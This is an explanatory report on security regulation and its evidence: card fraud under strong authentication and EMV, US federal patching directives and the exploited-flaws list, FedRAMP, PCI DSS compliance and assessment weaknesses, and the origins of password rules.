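Providers across the market had implemented the rules by the end of 2020. In 2021, remote card fraud fell by 12 per cent while total card spending rose by 12 per cent, according to the European Central Bank's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021*. Overall card fraud fell to 0.028 per cent of spending, compared with a peak of 0.048 per cent in 2008. However, the pandemic makes 2021 an unusual year to judge by, and fraud on payments to merchants outside the European payments area rose by 6 per cent.

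The latest figures, for 2024, are in the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). They come from payment providers, while the 2021 figures came from card networks, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

| Card payments, 2024 | Fraud as a share of value |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.033% |
| In person | 0.007% |
| Remote | 0.091% |

Within the European Economic Area, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the merchant's payment provider was outside the area, where the law may not require strong authentication, payments without it had three times the fraud rate of those with it. Card fraud rates were also about 17 times higher for payments outside the area than for domestic ones, though differences between merchants and countries must explain part of that gap.

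Selection affects the comparison inside the area too, because providers exempt payments that they consider safe, which should make the unauthenticated group look better. This effect can be strong enough that authenticated bank transfers have a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones. Authenticated card payments still have a lower fraud rate than unauthenticated ones, which suggests that authentication works, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Providers could also use the exemptions to evade the rules. They reported 26 per cent of unauthenticated remote card payments as outside the law's scope, and the EBA and ECB want to know whether they are applying the rules correctly.

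Criminals have responded by deceiving customers. In Britain they trick people into reading out one-time passcodes, then use the codes to shop or to add the victim's card to a phone. Remote card fraud reached a record 3.2 million cases in 2025, but the average loss had fallen from £300 in 2016 to £132, and UK Finance credits authentication with reducing it. EBA (2025) likewise concludes that authentication still works against the fraud regulators designed it to stop, while manipulation of payers is growing.

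Fraud victims often send the money to the criminal themselves, by bank transfer. British losses to these scams rose by 19 per cent in 2025 to £576.4 million. Even if all of this were displaced card fraud, the combined loss from card fraud and these scams would be about 11p per £100 of card spending, below the 14.1p of 2004.

These scams also show a limit of shifting liability. British banks now have to reimburse most victims, and in the first year they repaid 88 per cent of the losses that the rule covers. UK Finance, whose members pay these reimbursements and want technology companies to share the cost, says that this isn't stopping the fraud. Its figures suggest that liability can help where banks have a way to detect the scam. Losses fell to their lowest since 2020 in most types of scam that divert a payment meant for someone else, where a bank can check whether the account name matches.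 Losses rose by 35 per cent in scams where the victim pays the intended person for something that never arrives, such as a fake investment, because the name check can't catch these. The shop in the earlier example could buy a terminal that worked, but banks have no equivalent tool to protect a customer who trusts the criminal.

### What EMV fixed and what it left open

EMV prescribes a specific mechanism, in which the chip computes a new code for each payment with a key that never leaves the chip. Cards and terminals from different makers must also be able to work together anywhere.

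The cryptography is easier to change. A terminal passes the card's code to the bank without needing to interpret it, so a bank can switch to a stronger method by issuing new cards, and shops can keep their equipment. The specification now allows AES, a modern cipher, as well as triple DES, which builds on a design from the 1970s. Old methods disappear as cards expire, without a recall, though more slowly now that British banks are starting to issue cards that last longer. Terminals check some cards themselves, using public keys that the card networks publish with expiry dates, and those dates trigger revision. Manufacturers can also update terminal software without changing the messages between card and bank.

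EMV also leaves open how customers prove that a card is theirs. Britain chose the PIN, and losses on lost and stolen cards fell by 22 per cent in the first year. In the United States, where most in-person credit card payments did not use a PIN, the same losses rose by 11 per cent between 2015 and 2016, from $730 million to $810 million. American fraud losses in 2015 were about 4 cents per $100 on face-to-face payments and cash withdrawals with a PIN, compared with nearly 13 cents on card payments without one.

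## US federal patching deadlines and the list of exploited flaws

Shops bought chip terminals because fraud would otherwise have cost them money. US federal agencies don't lose money in this way when they patch slowly, so the government sets them deadlines. Since 2015 it has ordered civilian agencies to repair serious software flaws within a fixed number of days, and it has changed both the number of days and how it picks the flaws several times.

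These orders are called binding operational directives. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issues them, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems.

### From 30 days to 15

Before the first deadline, DHS was already scanning agencies' internet-facing systems and sending each agency a weekly report of the flaws it found. CISA's *BOD 15-01*, from May 2015, gave agencies 30 days from the report to deal with any critical flaw, meaning one that scored ten out of ten on CVSS, the common scale for the severity of flaws. An agency that needed longer had to tell DHS why and when it would finish. Repaired flaws dropped off the report after the next scan.

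In April 2019 CISA's *BOD 19-02* halved the deadline for critical flaws to 15 days, counted from the scan that first detected the flaw, and added a 30-day deadline for high-severity flaws. According to FCW's *DHS orders faster patching from federal agencies* (2019), DHS made these changes because attackers were exploiting flaws sooner after discovery.

### Did agencies patch faster?

Chris Krebs, then head of CISA, credited the 2015 directive with cutting the average repair time for critical flaws from 149 days to 20, according to FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*. But Manfra, another DHS official, told Congress that the average was more than 200 days in fiscal 2014 and 10 to 15 days after the directive, MeriTalk reported.

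The best data come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) used DHS's scan results.

| Year of the directive | Critical flaws closed within 30 days | Median days to close | Mean days to close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2015 to May 2016 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
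| May 2016 to May 2017 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| May 2017 to May 2018 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| May 2018 to May 2019 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

DHS blamed the drop in the last year on a 35-day government shutdown, which sent home many of the people who repair flaws. The mean for that year was 34 days, well above the 20 that Krebs quoted just before the year ended. GAO prefers the median because a few very slow repairs pull up the mean, and they could have pulled up the 149-day baseline too. GAO's series also starts on the day of the directive, so it can't be used to confirm any earlier figure.

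DHS's scan counts allow a rough check of the "after" figure. Manfra said that the scans found about 40 critical flaws open at any one time from December 2015, according to Federal News Network. Over the directive's four years, they found about 3,600 in total, or 2.5 a day. At those rates, each flaw stayed open for 16 days on average, which fits GAO's means for the second and third years. At the baseline of 149 days per repair, agencies would have had about 370 open at once. So if the baseline is right, the number of critical flaws that an attacker could find from the internet fell by nearly 90%.

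The directive may not be the only reason agencies patched faster. MeriTalk notes that it followed several cyberattacks, including the theft of some 4 million workers' records from the Office of Personnel Management. Those attacks could have scared agencies into patching faster anyway. Still, agencies had no government-wide time limit for critical flaws before 2015, and DHS measured the repairs itself. This makes the evidence stronger than most audit reports, though it covers only repair times and not break-ins.

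Compliance with other directives was much worse. One from 2016 gave agencies 45 days to secure network equipment such as firewalls. Six months later they had dealt with about half of the affected devices, and they finished in October 2018, two years late. Much of this equipment was inside agencies' networks, where DHS's scans could not reach it, so DHS had to rely on the agencies' own reports. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the June 2025 deadline in a directive on cloud settings, and that 78 still did not comply in February 2026. The DHS inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies comply fully and on time.

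Outside checks probably explain part of the difference. The tasks also differed, because replacing an obsolete firewall takes longer than installing an update. Even with scans, agencies fell short of DHS's goals. DHS (2019) reported that they fixed 52 per cent of significant flaws on time in fiscal 2018 and 59 per cent in 2019, though the time limits for this measure did not match the 30-day rule. DHS had lowered its target from 80 to 70 per cent in the same year that it tightened the rule.

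### How a flaw gets on the list

A severity score measures how much damage a flaw could do, whether or not anyone is exploiting it. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, attackers have exploited less than 4 per cent of all known flaws. They also combine flaws with lower scores, using one to get in and another to gain more control. An agency that patches in order of score can therefore spend weeks on flaws nobody attacks while leaving exploited ones open.

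The 2021 directive created a public list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Agencies had two weeks to fix each listed flaw, or six months if its identification number was assigned before 2021. CISA could change these limits if the risk was grave. The rule covered all of an agency's systems, including those not reachable from the internet.

CISA decides what goes on the list. A flaw must meet three conditions, which CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains:

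- It has a number in the CVE catalogue.
- There is reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack, or tried to. An attack on a decoy system counts. Scanning for the flaw doesn't, and neither does publishing code that shows how an attack would work.
- There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the supplier.

Most of the evidence of exploitation comes from security companies, researchers and partner governments, and CISA meets with them to review it. Its analysts also search public sources every day. They accept a supplier's own advisory as accurate but trace press reports back to the original source. If they aren't fully convinced, they record the flaw and wait for more evidence. Once CISA has the evidence, it lists the flaw within 24 hours.

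Agencies cannot get waivers, so one that can't install an update must take the machine off its network or isolate it. CISA removes an entry from the list only if the supplier's update does more harm than the flaw, and restores the entry when the supplier has fixed the update.

This design lets the rule stay the same while the list changes. The instruction to fix every listed flaw within two weeks stood for more than four years, and during that time CISA could add a flaw in a day without consulting anyone on new wording. Each confirmed attack triggers an update to the list, whereas Cyber Essentials is updated through an annual review. Attacks don't trigger changes to the deadline, which CISA has had to rewrite separately.

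The evidence that the list speeds up repairs is weaker than the evidence for the 2015 directive. Agencies reported their own progress, largely through a shared dashboard, and faced no penalty for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, found that organisations in general fully fixed 26 per cent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full repair was 43 days, three times the federal limit, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. But these figures don't separate federal agencies from companies, which are free to ignore the list. They also don't compare listed flaws with unlisted ones, which might take much longer to fix.

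### What the list misses

A flaw can't enter the list until someone has exploited it, so the list comes too late to protect the first victims. CISA's figures suggest that this is a serious limit. Of all exploited flaws, attackers use 42 per cent on the day they become public, 50 per cent within two days and 75 per cent within 28 days.

By these figures, cutting the deadline from 30 days to three would only raise the share of exploited flaws fixed before the first attack from about a quarter to about half, if the clock started when a flaw became public and every agency took all the time allowed. In practice agencies would do somewhat better, because the first attack on a flaw is rarely against one of them.

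The list also leaves out flaws that have no CVE number and flaws whose exploitation nobody has noticed. It omits flaws with no clear remedy, although an agency may be in most danger while it waits for a supplier to produce one. Installing an update also does not remove an intruder who has already got in.

### The 2026 directive

In June 2026 CISA replaced both the 2019 and the 2021 directives. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the deadline for each flaw by asking four questions:

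- Can outsiders reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on the list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions, and each agency answers the first itself. Severity scores no longer affect the deadline. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that gets the worst answer on all four. For other flaws, *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026), a post by an engineer at a security company, gives deadlines of 14 days, 60 days or the next major upgrade.

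The new rule partly closes both gaps. Whether a flaw is on the list is now only one of the four questions, so a dangerous flaw can get a deadline before anyone has exploited it. In the most urgent cases, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before the update.

It also partly addresses Healey's objection that fixed patching deadlines are too specific. The deadlines are still set in days, but they vary with the system. An agency that takes a machine off the internet can get more time to repair it, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy.

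CISA tried the questions on the flaws at one large agency. About 1 per cent had to be fixed within three days, 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade, and the rest had deadlines of 14 or 60 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and said on LinkedIn he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Updating a product that needs a security certificate can also invalidate the certificate.

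Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new limits, so there are no results yet. CISA has promised regular reviews based on data about the directive's effects, which Carpenter welcomes. Agencies have already faced short deadlines in particular cases. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*, reported on flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, that could let attackers take over government web servers without a password.

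### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 software flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, the French technology site Clubic reported. VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws and attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent.

At that rate, attackers used about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws, against fewer than 700 of those from 2025. Agencies can therefore handle the surge far better with a list of exploited flaws than with a rule that treats every severe flaw as urgent, because the list lets them put off almost 99 flaws in every 100. But the number of urgent flaws has still doubled, and someone has to check the evidence for each. If CISA had to assess all 1,400, that would be more than four a day. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure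 threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency is meanwhile rebuilding after staffing cuts. A list that depends on daily work can fall behind if the agency maintaining it lacks staff, even though the rule hasn't changed.

It is less clear how much faster attackers have become. According to Checkmarx, a security vendor, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack was 840 days in 2018 and is now under two days (cited in Heaton, 2026, *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*). That is hard to reconcile with CISA's figures, which draw on data going back to 2019 and already showed half of exploited flaws in use within two days. The two sources probably count different things, and some of the apparent fall may come from the difference in method.

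AI gives a reason to expect attacks to speed up further. Heaton reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a chain of attack steps in three of ten benchmark cases, which no earlier model had managed. Checkmarx's researchers expect the gap to shrink to one minute by 2028. If they are even roughly right, a patching deadline measured in days will not protect an exposed system, and agencies will need automatic updates and fewer systems on the open internet.

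### FedRAMP's monthly scans

FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, has been much slower to change. Healey calls it notorious for putting compliance before security. The blank template for a provider's security plan is more than 50 pages long.

Most approved services had also been following a monthly scanning process. If a flaw became public the day after a scan, the provider might not find it for another month, while the new limit for the most urgent repairs is three days. In June 2026, FedRAMP (2026) called this process "insufficient".

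The replacement came out of FedRAMP 20x, a redesign of the scheme that uses continuous, automated checks of whether controls are working instead of periodic reports. Under its rules on flaws, providers judge whether attackers can reach and exploit each one. They must assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't. They may block a flaw temporarily while they work on a full repair.

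FedRAMP first proposed these rules in August 2025 and planned to make them compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. CISA's new directive forced it to bring those dates forward to 7 December 2026 and 7 March 2027. Without the directive, services could have kept the old monthly scans for almost ten months longer.

FedRAMP had tested the rules in 20x from late 2025, and with services approved under the older process from February to May 2026. Its June notice gives no repair times from either trial, so the case for the rules still rests on their design. But FedRAMP can revoke the certification of any cloud service that isn't following the rules when the grace period ends, a penalty CISA can't impose on agencies.

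## PCI DSS: the card industry's rules for merchants

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, sets security rules for every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. It protects the card number, which the chip leaves exposed. Most merchants choose and pay whoever checks their compliance, whereas DHS scans federal agencies itself.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

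Visa released the first version in December 2004. In 2006 it joined American Express, Discover, JCB and Mastercard in setting up the PCI Security Standards Council, which has maintained the standard ever since. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) lists the twelve requirements, which in short are to:

1. Control network traffic, for example with firewalls.
2. Configure systems securely.
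3. Protect stored card data.
4. Encrypt card data sent over public networks.
5. Protect systems from malicious software.
6. Develop and maintain secure software.
7. Give people access only to what their work requires.
8. Identify users and check their logins.
9. Restrict physical access to card data.
10. Log and monitor access.
11. Test systems and networks regularly.
12. Back all this up with policies and training.

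All five Cyber Essentials controls are in there, but in far more detail. The current version runs to about 360 pages.

The council can't punish anyone; the card networks enforce the standard through their contracts with banks. According to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data*, Visa can charge a merchant's bank if the merchant doesn't comply. In *Compliance Cautions*, by Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, an assessor puts fines for non-compliance at $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the merchant fixes the problem. After a breach, a merchant can also lose the right to take cards.

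The annual check depends on the merchant's size. These are the levels in Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI*:

| Mastercard payments a year | Annual check |
| --- | --- |
| More than 6 million | Full assessment and report |
| 1 to 6 million | Questionnaire, in some cases with a trained assessor |
| 20,000 to 1 million online | Questionnaire |
| All other merchants | Questionnaire |

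For a full assessment, an assessor inspects network settings and software updates on site and interviews staff. The merchant's own trained assessor or one of its executives may sign the report instead of an outsider. Mastercard doesn't require merchants in the bottom two groups to prove their compliance to it, though the merchants' banks must show that they manage the risk. Many merchants must also have a council-approved company remotely scan their internet-facing systems every three months.

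Visa excuses some merchants from proving that they comply. To qualify, a merchant must put at least 75 per cent of its transactions through chip terminals, or through approved systems that encrypt or replace the card number. These merchants still have to follow the standard, but Visa evidently thinks that making stolen data less useful can take the place of an audit.

### How many merchants comply

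Verizon sells PCI DSS assessments and has published compliance rates since 2010. Its most recent series uses data from six assessment companies, including Verizon. The figures come from interim assessments, which take place some months before the annual one. Nearly all of the organisations had passed an earlier assessment, so the rates show how many had kept every control in place since then.

| Year | Fully compliant |
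| --- | --- |
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2021 | 38.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |

The samples are small: the last two percentages match 11 organisations out of 34 and 9 out of 63, so a few firms could change them a lot. Full compliance is also a strict measure, because an organisation fails if it lacks a single control. The average organisation lacked 7.7 per cent of the controls it needed in 2019 and 4.5 per cent in 2023, even though the share of fully compliant organisations fell by almost half. Verizon thinks the work of moving to a new version of the standard probably contributed to the 2023 drop in full compliance.

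Still, most firms that pass an audit fall out of full compliance before the next one. *Beyond PCI*, a talk by Breat, a Verizon assessor, describes compliance that peaks at each assessment and declines in between, giving an "illusion of security". Requirement 11, which covers regular testing, had the lowest rate of full compliance in every year from 2014 to 2023. Firms that neglect testing are less likely to discover that their other controls have stopped working.

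### Do compliant merchants suffer fewer breaches?

The best evidence for the standard comes from organisations with confirmed card breaches. In 2018 Verizon reported that only 8.4 per cent of them had requirement 10, logging and monitoring, in place at the time of the breach, according to eWeek. At the 2023 interim assessments, 60.3 per cent of organisations met the requirement. If both figures described the same population, organisations that met it would have suffered breaches 94 per cent less often than the rest.

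The interim data and the breach data cover different populations, though. The organisations in the interim data had all paid for a full assessment, whereas a breached merchant could be a small shop that had only ever filled in a questionnaire. The years differ too. A more basic problem is that investigators arrive after card data has been stolen, often without anyone at the firm noticing. An unnoticed theft suggests that nobody was watching the logs, so a breach makes it more likely that investigators will mark requirement 10 as missing.

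The broader claim that breached firms are almost never compliant has the same flaw. Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* reports that the retailer Target, which lost 40 million card numbers in 2013, said in government filings that it expected a verdict of non-compliance because breached companies almost always get one. But 86 per cent of the organisations in Verizon's 2023 data were non-compliant at their interim assessment. If criminals had picked their victims from that group at random, investigators would have found about 86 per cent of the victims non-compliant even if compliance gave no protection.

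Investigators also have an advantage over auditors, because they can follow the intruder's route. If the intruder used an unpatched server, the firm has probably broken requirement 6, and if the intruder used a shared password, it has broken requirement 8. The requirements are so broad that almost any successful attack reveals a violation of one of them. The finding also affects what the firm owes, since Visa may waive its charges if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach.

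A fairer test would record which merchants were compliant at the start of a year and then count the breaches in each group. The card networks are well placed to do this because merchants send compliance documents to their banks, which report to the networks when required. The result would no longer be circular, because compliance would be judged before the breaches occurred. Careful firms would still be more likely to comply, however, so the selection effect would remain.

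### Six scanners and a shop full of flaws

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the security scans. They built an online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside, and had six scanning services examine it. After each scan, they fixed only the flaws the service required them to fix, then ordered another scan, until the shop passed. Four of the services were approved by the council, which requires a company to pass a supervised test.

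| Price | Approved by the council | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left when the shop passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

All six services certified the shop while it was still sending login details without encryption. None found the two places where an attacker could type database commands into a login form, a common attack called SQL injection. Price was a poor indicator of quality, since the $495 service used the $2,995 service's scanning system and got the same results. A merchant that switched from the strictest scanner to the cheapest approved one would have saved $1,940 a year and could have left eight more flaws unrepaired.

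Some of these failures are excusable, because a scanner has to avoid disrupting a live shop and can't find certain flaws without sending the kind of input an attacker would send. The council confirmed this difficulty when the researchers told it about their results. But technical limits don't explain why some services noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, an automatic failure under the scanning guidelines, and certified the shop anyway.

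The researchers then checked 1,203 real online shops with their own, less intrusive tool. They found at least one violation in 94 per cent of the shops, and a violation that should have disqualified the shop in 86 per cent. The tool tested for only 17 of the 29 flaws, so the true rates may be higher.

Four approved services are a small sample of the 97 companies on the council's list in April 2019, and the researchers didn't test on-site audits or count breaches. But they measured the shops directly, so their figures are better evidence of real compliance than merchants' questionnaires. Most online merchants also never see an on-site auditor, so scans and questionnaires are their only checks.

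### What remains after perfect compliance

Another weakness is that a firm could obey every word of the standard and still be insecure. Stevens and colleagues looked for such problems by reading the 2016 version of PCI DSS line by line, along with two other American standards, one for tax data and one for the electricity grid. They kept a problem only if every researcher agreed on it, and found 148 across the three. Experts who worked with the standards reviewed 49 of these problems. They had seen 36 in practice, thought another 10 plausible and rejected 3.

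The experts' jobs depended on these standards, which should have made them reluctant to find fault. But the researchers had deliberately included most of the highest-risk problems among the 49, so the confirmation rate may not hold for the rest. The findings are expert judgement, and nobody carried out an attack to check them.

Ten of the problems in PCI DSS involved a required action with no deadline, much like the Pentagon's "timely manner". The standard also did not count passwords as sensitive authentication data, so it did not protect the information an attacker could use to reset them. In the tax rules, the researchers found that compulsory password changes made security worse than having no such rule.

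The most interesting fault is that PCI DSS applies only to the segment of a firm's network that holds card data, so a firm could pass with no security at all in the rest. An intruder could break into an unprotected office computer and work towards the card data from there. The researchers thought such an attack would seldom succeed, because several things have to go wrong, but would do severe damage if it did.

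They also had trouble reporting the flaws they found. Anyone who discovers a software flaw can get a CVE number for it, but none of the three standards had a clear process for reporting flaws in the standard itself. Their work did lead to one change in PCI DSS.

### Target

Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told a Senate committee that the company had held a certificate of PCI DSS compliance "as recently as September 2013", Digital Transactions reported. That November and December, criminals stole about 40 million card numbers from Target. They also took personal information, such as addresses and phone numbers, on up to 70 million customers, according to Weiss and Miller's briefing for Congress, *The Target Data Breach* (2014).

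Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon to look for weaknesses in its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, obtained the confidential results. Verizon's testers found that nothing would have stopped an attacker inside the network from taking control of every cash register in Target's stores.

Security can lapse after an audit, but such a large network seems unlikely to have lost its internal barriers in two months. The scope rule is a better explanation. If the assessor accepted that the registers were in their own segment, much of the network would have fallen outside the audit. But Verizon's results suggest that nothing effective separated the registers from the rest of the network, so all of it should have been in scope. In that case the standard already covered the weakness, and the audit missed it. This is an inference, because Mulligan gave the senators no details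 of the audit.

The assessor was Trustwave, a Chicago security company. The Star Tribune found at least six other companies that were breached after passing a Trustwave review. One was Heartland, a payment processor that lost card data on a similar scale in 2008, about two months after Trustwave judged it compliant. The count of six is hard to interpret because Trustwave was one of the biggest assessors and would have had more breached clients than most even if its work was excellent. Visa and Mastercard don't disclose which assessor checks which merchant, so outsiders can't compare the assessors' records.

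### When the merchant pays the assessor

Merchants choose and pay their own assessors, and can replace them the next year. A strict assessor costs a merchant more, because the merchant has to fix whatever the assessor finds, but a lenient assessor's certificate is worth just as much. The secrecy of the lists makes this worse. If banks and the public could see that one assessor's clients kept losing card data, that assessor's certificates would lose value and merchants would have a reason to pay for a better one. Product certification has a similar weakness, since vendors pay the laboratories that test their products.

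How much this matters depends on how much room assessors have for judgement. Verizon, itself an assessor, says that whether a control is in place is still largely a matter of opinion and depends partly on how willing assessors are to "probe deeper".

The scanner test is the most direct evidence that the arrangement weakens the checks, because services certified a shop despite faults they had already found. It isn't proof, since the researchers had no scanners paid by someone else for comparison. The Target case is also consistent with this explanation, but the assessor could have made an honest mistake.

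Banks have a similar conflict of interest. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, point out that the bank that polices a merchant also earns money from it and may not want to lose it as a customer. They recommend an independent supervisor and public disclosure of which merchants comply, which would also address the secrecy problem.

Park and Hastings's statistical argument for stronger enforcement is much weaker. They compare PCI DSS's 32 per cent compliance rate with 92 per cent for HIPAA, the American health-record law, and attribute the difference partly to penalties. But nobody measured the HIPAA rate. They divided the number of organisations penalised in 2022 by the number covered, multiplied the result by 10,000 and subtracted it from one. Multiplying by 1,000 instead would have put HIPAA's rate above 99 per cent, and the formula would give 100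 per cent if the regulator penalised nobody.

The liability shift for chip cards avoids most of these problems. It charges a shop for each counterfeit payment, and the payment record shows who is at fault. Under PCI DSS, a merchant that skimps on security will usually pay nothing for years and then may face a large bill after an investigation. Even the highest monthly fine adds up to only $1.2 million a year, which is very little for a national retailer.

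### Revisions

The council has kept updating the standard, though not always quickly. Verizon counts 11 updates since 2004. Most were small, and the version published in May 2018 stayed in force until March 2024, longer than any other. Version 4.0, published in March 2022, was the biggest change since the standard began.

Approved scans can help put a revision of the standard into practice. Version 3.2, from 2016, included an appendix to help firms move from SSL, an early method of encrypting web traffic, to secure versions of its successor, TLS. The shop that Rahaman and colleagues built accepted connections using TLS 1.0, the oldest version. The scanning rules didn't require merchants to fix this, but all four approved scanners did, and neither of the two unapproved scanners detected it. A scanning company can add such a check to its software once, and it then applies to every customer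 at the next quarterly scan.

Version 4 also introduced a "customized approach", which lets a merchant use a different control from the one specified, as long as it achieves the requirement's stated objective. Previously a merchant could use a substitute, called a compensating control, only if a technical or business obstacle prevented it from doing what the requirement specified. About a quarter of organisations used compensating controls in most recent years. The new approach makes a prescriptive standard partly outcome-based and less likely to go out of date, because merchants no longer have to wait for the council before adopting something better. But the assessor has to judge whether the substitute works, which gives more influence to someone the merchant is paying.

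The new version had 64 new requirements. Thirteen took effect with a firm's first version 4 assessment and the other 51 on 31 March 2025. *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3* (Sutcliffe, 2023) stated that the dates would stay the same. The council kept to them but narrowed one of the most important changes.

That change dealt with web skimming, in which criminals tamper with the scripts on a payment page so that they copy card details as the customer types. Web pages load many scripts from other companies, and a shop may not know when one of them has changed. In 2018, skimmers hit 380,000 transactions at a global airline. To counter such attacks, Version 4 added requirements 6.4.3 and 11.6.1, under which merchants must authorise the scripts on their payment pages, check that the scripts are intact, and detect unauthorised changes to the pages. These rules became compulsory seven years after the airline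 attack. For the last three of those years, the published text listed them as "best practices".

Shortly before the deadline, the PCI Security Standards Council removed both requirements from the questionnaire for merchants that outsource all their handling of card data. Lauren Holloway, the council's director of data security standards, said on its *Coffee with the Council Podcast* that smaller merchants in particular had found them hard to implement. Merchants using this questionnaire must now confirm that their site is not susceptible to script attacks. They can do this by using the techniques in the two requirements, or by getting confirmation from their payment provider that its system protects the page if the merchant installs it as instructed.

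This is a mild dilution. It is defensible, because a payment provider can protect thousands of small shops more competently than each could protect itself. But the shops now vouch for their own security at the point where web skimmers attack.

Version 4 did make another check stricter for online shops that use this questionnaire, which now need a scan by an approved company every three months, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Now is the Time for Organizations to Adopt the Future-Dated Requirements*. The scans may not do much to stop skimming, however. The test shop loaded scripts from other sites without checking that they were intact, and only one of the six scanners detected this flaw.

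## Password rules: regular changes and required symbols

For decades, standard security advice required regular password changes, which Stevens and colleagues criticised in the American tax-data rules, and a mix of capitals, digits and symbols in every password. By the early 2010s researchers had good evidence against both rules. NIST, the US standards agency, advised against them in 2017 and has prohibited them in its own guideline since 2025, but it can't make other organisations that copied the rules drop them.

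### Where the rules came from

Compulsory password changes began as a defence against attackers who guess passwords using stolen hashes (Singer and Anderson, 2013, *Rethinking Password Policies*). Systems normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can simply unscramble, so an attacker who steals the hashes has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. Early hashing methods were so weak that a government agency could try every possible password. The Green Book, an early guide from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave formulas that tied a password's minimum length to how long it would stay in use.

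Suppose an attacker needs a year to try every possible password. If a random password changes every three months, the attacker can try only a quarter of the possibilities before it expires, and so has a one in four chance of finding it. But if people pick ordinary words, the attacker starts with a dictionary and may well finish it on the first day, long before the password changes.

The origin of the symbol rule is less clear. Singer and Anderson tried to find the basis for the password rules at NASA, the US space agency. NASA cited standard settings for government computers, which came with no explanation. The settings appeared to derive from an update to Microsoft's Windows NT, whose code required at least six characters and a mix of character types. Microsoft gave no reasons either. Its next system, Windows 2000, made passwords expire after 42 days by default, while an NSA guide for Linux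 recommended 60 days, also without justification. Singer and Anderson, who wanted to abolish these rules, inferred the link to Windows NT from the resemblance. Still, the rules were in widely used software before NIST published its own estimate of their value.

### The 30-bit estimate

In December 2003 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to decide how sure they needed to be of a user's identity online, and asked NIST for technical guidance (NIST, 2004). In response, Burr, Dodson and Polk published NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* in 2004 and updated it in 2006. In an appendix, they estimated how hard it is to guess passwords that people choose.

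They measured this in bits of entropy, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. Eight random characters from the 94 on a keyboard have about 52 bits. People don't choose at random, so the appendix started instead from experiments by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had asked people to guess the next letter in a piece of English text. The first letter was hard to guess and later ones were much easier. For a password such as "Redcat1!", the estimate goes like this:

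| Part of the estimate | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| First character | 4 |
| Next seven characters, at 2 bits each | 14 |
| Rule requiring capitals and non-letters | 6 |
| Check against a dictionary of common passwords | 6 |
| Total | 30 |

With 30 bits, the password is about as hard to guess as one drawn at random from a billion possibilities. Without the two rules, it would have 18 bits, or about 262,000 possibilities. Each rule supposedly made guessing 64 times as hard.

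The estimate assumed that passwords resemble English text, which Burr and colleagues called "a big assumption" in the appendix. They had no large collection of real passwords because system administrators were reluctant to share them, and they warned readers to treat the figures as a very rough rule of thumb. They also predicted that people would meet the symbol rule by putting a capital at the start, punctuation at the end, or a dollar sign in place of an "s". They described the rule's benefit as "probably modest" but still credited it with six bits in the estimate.

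None of the guideline's worked examples uses 90-day password changes. For accounts that needed moderate protection, the guideline allowed an attacker who knew only the username a 1 in 16,384 chance of guessing the password during its lifetime. For a password with an estimated 30 bits of entropy, that sets a limit of about 65,000 wrong guesses. In one example, the system locks the account for 24 hours after six failures and the password changes every two years, so the attacker gets 4,380 guesses and would need 30 years to reach the limit. Without the symbol rule, the estimate drops to 24 bits and the limit to 1,024 guesses, so the password would have to change every 170 days.

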